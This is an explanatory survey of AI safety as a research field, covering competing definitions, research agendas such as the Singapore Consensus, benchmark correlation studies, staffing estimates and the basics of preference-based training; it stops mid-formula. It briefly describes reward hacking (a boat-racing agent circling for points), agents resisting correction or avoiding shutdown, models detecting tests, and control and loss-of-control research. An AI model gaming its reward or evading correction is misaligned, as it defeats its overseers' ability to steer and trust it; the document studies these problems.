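# AI safety as a research field: its problem areas and what surveys of experts say about priorities

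## What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is work aimed mainly at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. It draws on computer science, engineering, philosophy and public policy, and its products range from filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb to mathematical proofs about agents that nobody has built yet. Some researchers reserve the name for work on catastrophes, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems, while others include work on discrimination, privacy and misinformation. Researchers also disagree about whether to count work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general.

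These disputes matter in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a field's boundary affects which research people read and take seriously, who gets funding, and whom governments consult as experts. The boundary also affects surveys. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers, includes its own definition of AI safety research in the questionnaire.

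### Models, training and agents

Most current AI systems contain a *model*, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. The dominant technique is deep learning, which Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) describes as a neural network with many connected layers, trained on large datasets. The network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how much the output differs from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the function works well, although no engineer wrote the rules it follows. Habli argues that, as a result, developers can seldom specify exactly what they want the system to do or trace why it fails.

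A language model gets most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when developers train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question or follow it with more questions. Developers then train it further on much smaller datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations that contain good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the main model so that the second model scores its answers highly. These steps produce the *chat models* that the public uses. They mostly change how a model uses its knowledge rather than removing it. Users can therefore sometimes succeed with a *jailbreak*, an attempt to coax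 a chat model back into behaviour that its developers trained it to avoid.

An *AI agent* is a system in which a model chooses actions as well as words. Software around the model lets it run code, browse websites or send email, and shows it the result of each step so that it can choose the next. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does damage only if somebody follows it, an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files.

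### How the field got its name

Concern about advanced AI, work on unreliable machine learning and conventional safety engineering developed largely separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the concern about advanced AI to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed human-level AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The usual argument is that more capable systems will pursue longer-range goals with less supervision, and that those goals may conflict with human interests. On this view, a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to acquire resources and power, because they help with almost any goal.

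*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned some concerns about AI safety into five problems that researchers could study experimentally: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), supervising work that people cannot easily check, exploring safely, and handling inputs unlike the training data. Someone building a warehouse robot could recognise these problems regardless of their views on superintelligence.

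Safety engineers had worked for decades on reactors, railways and aircraft. They list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and explain in a document called a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. As machine learning entered cars and hospitals, these engineers applied their methods there too.

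By 2023 governments were using "AI safety" to cover risks ranging from biased software to superintelligence that humans can't control. The discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, which it has since renamed the AI Security Institute.

### The broad definition and the case for it

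The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The kind and size of the harm do not matter, so a study of racial bias in face recognition counts as much as a study of AI takeover. The definition still excludes some work on the ethics of AI. For example, whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm make decisions is a question about power more than harm. Redress for people whom an algorithm has already wronged is a matter of justice, and research on how AI could widen political representation is meant to produce a benefit.

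Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if they saw it, but that the field often behaves as if it were false. Their first example is the habit of treating AI safety as the study of catastrophe from future systems, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. Wikipedia's article, for instance, opens with harm in general and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. The narrower definition now has institutional support too. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that uses language models to classify research, defines AI safety around misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that the definition dominates the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and so determines which risks those companies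 act on.

The other tendency, the Engineering Conception, is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that a project counts only if it uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't object to the milder and common claim that AI researchers should learn from engineers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) seems to reflect this milder claim. It arranges research on system development by the "classic safety engineering framework" (specify the behaviour, design a system to match, verify that it does), but it also covers society's resilience to incidents, much of which lies outside the design of any one system.

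Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions by asking what a concept of AI safety is for. They say it should help reduce harm and explain why the field's standard research programmes belong together.

There is a good case that a broad definition describes the field better than a narrow one. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods are largely the same whatever the scale of the harm. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its pretraining text contained such material. Limiting the definition to catastrophic harm would split this work, and limiting it to engineering would exclude the theoretical arguments about power-seeking agents with which part of the field began.

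The practical argument is weaker. It compares three imaginary research communities. The first ranks all projects by how much harm they should prevent. The second does the same but considers only projects that address future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community prevents the most harm, but that almost follows from the setup, since people who choose well from a full list cannot do worse than people who choose well from a shortened one. The argument needs evidence that a broad definition of AI safety would lead real funders and researchers to choose projects by merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer plausible reasons to expect this but no data.

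They do answer the worry that catastrophe research would lose out under a broad label. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it deserved to, though they suspect that it often does not. This assumes that people can judge merit equally well across the whole field. Yet they observe in the same paper that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. If so, even fair-minded judges would tend to favour work on present harms, where they can see results.

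The word "aimed" in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also causes a problem. They object that under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentions future systems would count. Their own definition also makes similar work count or not depending on its stated purpose. Suppose two teams train image classifiers to cope with blurred pictures, one to prevent car accidents and the other to sort holiday photographs. Only the first team's work would count as safety research, but the second team's could also count if its paper gave accident prevention as the purpose.

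The broad definition is still usable. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to assemble 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests with a score) on topics from bias to jailbreaks. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates and that only 36 distinguished degrees of severity. A field that includes every kind of harm needs a way to compare harms, and most of these benchmarks do not provide one.

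### Safety as engineers define it

The engineering tradition is best at comparing harms. Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This describes a condition rather than a field, but it implies that work counts as AI safety research if it helps to bring that condition about or to show whether it holds.

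In Habli's definition, "risk" combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on who accepts it and in exchange for what, and Habli regards this as a social decision that affected people should share in. The word "use" makes safety depend on the whole setting. A diagnostic model might be safe beside a doctor who has time to check it but unsafe in a hospital that relies on it to cover staff shortages. Habli accepts a wide range of harms, including discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. The definition therefore covers about as broad a range of harms as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, but requires more attention to context and probability.

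That demand is hard to meet for general-purpose models. Misreading a "slow down" sign in fog is an identifiable hazard because a sign-reading system has a known purpose. Habli notes that developers of general-purpose models often avoid stating a purpose, and companies that build products on these models often cannot examine the model or its training data.

Some definitions of safety also depend on intent. Safety engineers traditionally call an unintended harm an accident and a malicious one a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an attacker. By that definition, much of what AI companies call safety work counts as AI security.

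In 2025, Fearnley and Habli found no clear consensus, in practice or in academic writing, about what a safe AI system is. They attribute this to "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. Their baseline is traditional safety science, which dealt with damage to health, property and the environment. The word "safety" has since expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

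In Fearnley and Habli's account, algorithmic bias and extinction are both recent additions to the meaning of "safety", so neither side in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety can claim the word on the grounds that its concern came first. But this finding depends on the baseline, which they chose partly because industrial standards already use it. Had they started from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, car crashes would be the recent addition. They decline to say whether the broader meaning is good overall. It pushes the writers of safety cases to state which harms they mean, but it also causes disagreement. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

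Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, would rather replace the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like a laptop, which people can use well or badly but nobody calls safe or unsafe in itself. In his view, "responsible AI" would put the duty on those who build and use applications. He also thinks the 2023 summit wasted time on science-fiction fears, and he hopes that different language will speed up AI's benefits.

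He concedes that some products, such as a badly built aeroplane, are dangerous even when the user is skilled and attentive. His case therefore depends on AI models being more like laptops than aeroplanes, and he gives little reason to think so beyond the generality of the technology. Habli agrees with him that whether AI is safe depends on how it is used. But a company that cannot inspect the model underneath its product cannot estimate how often that model will fail, however responsible the company is. Part of the risk then comes from the model itself, much as part of an airline's risk comes from faults in the aircraft it buys.

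### Where safety ends and capabilities begin

The other disputed boundary is between safety research and capabilities research, which mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. The two overlap because a model that reasons better also makes fewer dangerous mistakes. If every such improvement counted as safety research, nearly all AI research would qualify.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says on its *AI Safety Research* page that it does not pursue work that improves safety "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". It wants its research to improve safety *differentially*, that is, by more than ordinary progress would. The same page also lists several benchmarks under the heading of capability, including Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Measuring an ability does not add to it, so these benchmarks do not strictly break this rule, but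 developers do train towards popular benchmarks, which can improve the abilities being measured.

Researchers at the centre and several universities then tried to measure the overlap. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks track general capability so closely that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They tested 24 base models and 22 chat models, and analysed the two groups separately.

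A model's capabilities score combines its results on 14 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The results form a table *A*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and each column is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The principal component *v* of the rank correlations between columns is a set of weights that gives more weight to benchmarks whose results rise and fall together. A model's score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results, which is its entry in *Av*. This score accounted for 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models, and it correlated at 0.96 with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

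For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety results and their capabilities scores. A correlation near +1 means more capable models consistently score as safer on that test, and one near −1 means they consistently score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Preferring truths to common falsehoods | 0.83 |
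| ETHICS (average) | Making accepted moral judgements | 0.80 |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with deliberately altered text | 0.68 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE test | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 0.55 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.73 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.87 |

The benchmarks in the top rows are the candidates for safetywashing, since a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. WMDP, in the bottom row, is a multiple-choice exam on dangerous subjects in which models that know less get better safety scores, so a knowledgeable model is almost bound to do badly. The cyberattack test's correlation was −0.25 among base models and +0.55 among chat models. A benchmark's correlation therefore depends on the kind of model tested, and later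 training can reverse its sign.

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks have a low correlation with capability and that new safety methods raise that correlation. The aim is to find problems that larger models will not solve unaided, then devise training that makes larger models solve them.

A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is sound, however, because a test that measures nothing would have one too. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, adds that correlations change over time. TruthfulQA, for example, tracked capability less closely among weaker models. A reader replied to the summary that correlation also ignores the size of the gain, and that nobody can advertise a great advance on a test where all models score almost the same.

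Later studies support the main finding but also complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so a test can track capability even when stronger models do worse on it. Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones did emerge as distinct things to measure.

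Their most telling example is the accuracy score on the bias benchmark BBQ, often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may reason badly. Across models, the score correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

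The choice of metric can affect whether a benchmark appears to measure safety or general capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether the recorded actions of an agent were unsafe. The benchmark's headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but across eighteen models the correlation was +0.02. This is a reason for caution about any correlation based on a couple of dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*.

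There still seems to be work for safety research to do beyond improving general capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of work on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from general gains in capability.

### Three projects, sorted by each definition

Suppose a funder receives three proposals. One team will audit a hiring model for racial bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Another will build a filter that detects jailbreaks. A mathematician hopes to prove that avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of possible goals.

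| Definition | Bias audit | Jailbreak defence | Proof about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Counts | Counts | Counts if meant to help prevent harm |
| Catastrophic Conception | Does not count | Counts if tied to future catastrophe | Counts |
| Engineering Conception | Counts if run as a hazard analysis | Counts | Does not count |
| Habli | Counts | Security, where the harm is malicious | Hard to place |
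| *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Counts | Security | Counts |
| *Whose Safety?* | AI ethics | Counts | Counts |
| Ng's "responsible AI" | Counts | Counts | Does not fit |

Whether the audit counts as AI safety research depends on which harms the definition covers. It can also depend on the audit's purpose. If the team wanted only to win compensation for rejected applicants, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would class the work as a pursuit of justice rather than safety research. The Center for AI Safety's rule would not exclude the audit, because an audit does not make the model more capable, although the centre focuses on risks to society as a whole.

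Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks was largely unrelated to general capability, so larger models will not become resistant just by being larger. By that measure, the jailbreak filter is a strong candidate for safety research, but a strict division between safety and security would classify it as security.

The proof is the hardest to judge. It concerns no particular system, so Habli's questions about use and likelihood have no answers yet, and at most it identifies a hazard for engineers to look for later. Ren and colleagues' test doesn't apply either, because it relies on correlating benchmark scores, and a theorem has none.

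## How research agendas divide the field

Researchers who agree on what counts as AI safety research still divide it up in different ways. Some group problems by what goes wrong inside a system, and others by what people can do about it or when they can do it. These choices can affect how problems are ranked, because a problem without its own category is easy to overlook.

### From five problems to four areas

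*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers only accidents caused by poor design. It sorts its five problems by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Some accidents can happen because the designer gives a cleaning robot the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase in its way (a harmful side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera (reward hacking). Accidents can also happen when the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough (scalable oversight). For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Other accidents come from the learning process. A robot that experiments with mopping techniques should never try putting a wet mop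 in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues considered limiting side effects with a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version is the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the room's present state *sᵢ* and its starting state *s₀*. A robot with this penalty would leave the vase alone, but it would also try to stop everybody else from moving anything. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another option is to penalise the robot's control over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. This measure can understate the robot's influence, since a button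 that cuts the power to a million homes gives only one bit of control, the choice to press it or not.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though it expresses strong support for work on them. It also avoids scenarios about superintelligence, on the grounds that they make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative.

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, sorted the problems of machine learning (ML) by what researchers can do about a hazard:

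- **Robustness** research helps systems withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign printed on a shirt, for example.
- **Monitoring** research helps people notice hazards. It covers misuse, overconfident predictions and hidden functions, such as a face-recognition gate that secretly opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.
- **Alignment** research tries to give models goals that reflect human values. Such goals are hard to specify and to optimise, and the measurable stand-ins for them are easy to game.
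- **Systemic safety** research uses machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, for instance by patching insecure software or helping institutions to forecast events.

In the later scheme, side effects and reward hacking became part of alignment, distributional shift became part of robustness, and safe exploration no longer had its own heading. Attackers now appeared throughout, although Amodei and colleagues had left them to security researchers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes the later scheme as wider because it adds monitoring and systemic effects.

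The arrival of large models partly explains the change. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that bigger versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, could do arithmetic without being explicitly trained to. The developer of a language model may have to find out what it can do, which the designer of a cleaning robot already roughly knows. Hendrycks and colleagues describe policy work as integral to safe deployment but leave it out of their agenda because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

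### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Both of those papers came from a few authors at American companies and universities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its fourteen-member steering committee includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, and from universities and non-profits.

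The writers updated the previous year's edition using the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed evidence review that Bengio chairs, and other research agendas. They sent the draft to everyone attending a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They don't mention a vote or ranking. A topic's inclusion therefore suggests that few contributors objected to it, but is weak evidence of how many thought it urgent.

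The document covers technical research on general-purpose AI, so it leaves out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Its four areas, which roughly follow the life of a system, are assessing its risks, building it, controlling it once it is running, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Bengio and colleagues call this defence in depth, because each layer can catch problems the others miss.

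| Area | Sub-area | What researchers try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | System evaluations | Test what models can do and tend to do |
| | System safety assessment | Check whether organisations notice and act on warnings |
| | Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction | Measure and forecast effects on jobs, privacy, mental health and so on |
| | Loss-of-control risk assessment | Judge how AI systems might escape human control, and how likely that is |
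| | Secure evaluation infrastructure | Let outsiders test a model without exposing company secrets |
| Development | Specification and validation | State what a system should do, and check that this is what people need |
| | Design and implementation | Build a system that does it |
| | Verification | Check the result through simulated attacks, mathematics and study of the model's internals |
| Control | Control, monitoring and intervention | Watch running systems and step in when necessary |
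| | Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems | Supervise systems that are more capable than their overseers |
| Societal resilience | AI ecosystem monitoring | Track models, AI-generated content, computing power and companies' internal use of AI |
| | Incident response and resilience | Prepare for attacks and accidents, report them and recover |
| | Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents | Give agents identities and rules for dealing with one another |

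The design and implementation sub-area has the most topics, with seven: training data, truthfulness, avoiding hazardous capabilities, resistance to attack, open-weight models (which anybody can download and modify), AI agents, and interaction between agents.

Bengio and colleagues also sort the same research for officials by the harm or technology it concerns. This list covers cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models and loss of control. Work grouped together in one list can be separated in the other. For example, a filter that removes dangerous material from training data is under design in the main list, but under biological security, child safety and open-weight models in the list for officials. Asking experts to rank methods may therefore give a different picture from asking them to rank harms.

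A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include granting an agent only the access its task requires, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure people can interrupt it.

### What changed from 2025, and what contributors still dispute

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had participants from 11 countries and divided the field into three areas. Societal resilience was a short section within the control area. Bengio and colleagues later made it a separate area because growing numbers of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

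Several other additions reflect changes in the technology. Open-weight models now have their own heading. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, and nobody can recall them after release. Agents have three new headings, which cover building them safely, their interactions with one another, and the institutions around them. The new edition also gives more attention to models that can detect when someone is testing them, and to developers that use AI to build and supervise their own models.

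Other topics lost their separate headings, including the science of measurement, precise editing of models, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to see whether safety methods can find it. The 2025 edition also had a heading that covered both corrigibility, the property of letting authorised people correct an agent or shut it down, and the mathematical study of idealised agents. A proof that avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve its goals would have fitted under that heading, but it has no obvious place in the 2026 list.

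In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" but add that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. They don't say who disagreed or about what. Both statements can be true if contributors agreed on which problems to list but not on how to rank them. Agreement on the list would help a government plan a broad programme, but it would be little help to a funder who can afford only one of the thirteen sub-areas.

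In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others think it likely. This split may help explain disagreement over priorities, since someone in the first group has little reason to put supervising superhuman systems ahead of protecting children from abusive images.

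Bengio and colleagues also have doubts about some of the priorities in their 2026 text. They say it is unclear how much practical value the study of models' internal mechanisms adds to simpler methods. They warn that better oversight of highly capable systems could amount to safetywashing if developers use it to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. They question whether research is the main obstacle to safety, since existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to get companies to use them. If research is not the main obstacle, some of the most valuable work may be the policy research that the document leaves out.

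### A map drawn from published papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what researchers had published rather than what committees think people should work on. They searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage of a system's life. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Tracing citations to and from 11 influential papers added 117 more.

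They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383. They labelled each by the risk it addressed, using eight types based on an earlier scheme from DeepMind. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled data
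2. lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody understands
3. system misspecification, where designers misunderstand what a system is for
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, where conditions change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards

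Papers that directly discussed existential risk fell into the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering. They argue this type by type, without giving an overall figure for engineering's share. Work on noisy data, for example, resembles efforts to make aircraft and reactors reliable, and work on adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity. They also think the common association of AI safety with existential risk puts off researchers who would otherwise contribute.

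Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search probably exaggerates the engineering side of the field. "Robust" is a common term in statistics and machine learning, so the search inevitably found many papers on noisy data. It mostly missed preprints, company research and discussion sites such as the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the work on advanced AI appears. They acknowledge these gaps. The search also ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, too early to catch most research on modern chatbots. The review is therefore good evidence that peer-reviewed AI safety research was much broader than existential risk, but weaker evidence about how safety researchers spend their time now.

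### The four maps compared

The table matches the categories by subject. The matches are approximate, because the maps sort by different principles.

| Problem | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the right goal | Side effects, reward hacking | Alignment | Misspecification, control enforcement, undesirable behaviour | Specification and validation |
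| Supervising work that people can't easily check | Scalable oversight | Partly under alignment | Partly under control enforcement | Highly capable AI systems |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Distributional shift | Robustness | Noise and outliers, non-stationary distributions | Verification |
| Deliberate attacks | Left out | Robustness, monitoring | Adversarial attacks | Design, verification |
| Learning by trial and error | Safe exploration | No heading | Unsafe exploration | No heading |
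| Finding out what a model can do and why | No heading | Monitoring | Lack of monitoring | Risk assessment, verification |
| Dangers outside the system itself | Left out | Systemic safety | Partly under control enforcement | Societal resilience |
| Main omissions | Privacy, security, fairness, economics, policy | Policy and governance | Most preprints and forum posts, and anything after November 2023 | Policy research, narrow AI systems |

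A problem can drop off the experts' maps while people still work on it. For example, neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues give safe exploration a heading, yet it was the fifth most common of the eight risks in the published papers. None of the four maps has a heading for policy research. Surveys have used much finer divisions, such as the 105 research areas in one by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the 24 risks in a list from MIT.

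### How much work each area gets

The most detailed recent count of research by topic is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research. It covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025, and groups papers and blog posts that share a method or aim into "research agendas". The reviewers collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. They left out misuse, policy, societal resilience and general capability tests, so the review covers only some of the topics in the Singapore Consensus.

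Adding up the outputs listed under each agenda gives these totals:

| Group of agendas | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour, mostly from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Problems involving many agents or many people's values | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
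| Systems that are safe by construction | 13 | 2% |

The same work can appear under more than one agenda, so these are counts of listings, not separate papers. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and missed some mistakes. A reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that three of the company's listed outputs had correct links but invented titles.

The largest agenda, with 57 outputs, was attacking current models to see what they do. Sparse coding, which tries to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, was second with 44. None of the agendas was about noisy data, the most common concern in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sample. The two reviews cover different periods and draw on different communities. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases, while Arb Research went through alignment preprints, the AI Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter posts.

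The review's web edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also matches agendas to a list of supposedly fundamental problems. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 to corrigibility. But a large number of agendas doesn't imply a large number of people. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time staff work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

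In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Part of the increase comes from including organisations that the earlier count missed.

The staffing figures are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The totals for active technical organisations are 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in language model safety and 190 in miscellaneous research, with the rest in smaller categories. Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability.

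Like Arb Research's totals, these figures suggest that interpretability and evaluations are large areas and that theory is a small one. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has 8 people on McAleese's list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which used to have 10 people in this category, now appears among the advocacy groups.

The overall figure is almost certainly too low. One reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 30. Another suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher, because the estimates for past years kept rising. In a discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) on another forum, a reader thought dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese agreed to add the ones the reader had named.

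The biggest uncertainty is whether to count the people who train commercial models to behave well. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models through repeated training, mostly at AI companies. It lists only 18 outputs for them, presumably because companies publish little of this work. McAleese counts 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, so that count must exclude most of these people. Their work makes chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Including all these workers would nearly double McAleese's total for the technical field.

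## Making AI systems pursue what people intend

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Much of the repeated training that occupies hundreds of staff at AI companies is an attempt at alignment. This is difficult because training can only raise or lower a numerical score, so somebody first has to express what people want as a score.

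In some tasks the designer can write the objective down, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in chess. But even in a game, the obvious score can be the wrong objective, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei showed in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. The points left out something the designers cared about. Stuart Russell has described this problem in general terms, and a later survey asked AI researchers about it.

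Nobody can write a formula for good advice or a fair summary, but people can usually say which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such choices to train AI systems.

### How training from preferences works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough.

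For a language model, the raters see a prompt *x* and two answers, *a* and *b*. Developers train a *reward model* that gives each answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised to rank competitors from the results of their matches, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers *a*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)]))

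Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

At first the reward model's scores are close to arbitrary. Training improves them by reducing a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

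If the reward model scored the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scored the rejected answer one point higher, the loss is about 1.31, so the training program makes a larger correction.

Developers then train the language model itself to produce answers that score well. They write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ for the same probability before this stage of training. The objective is to maximise the average of

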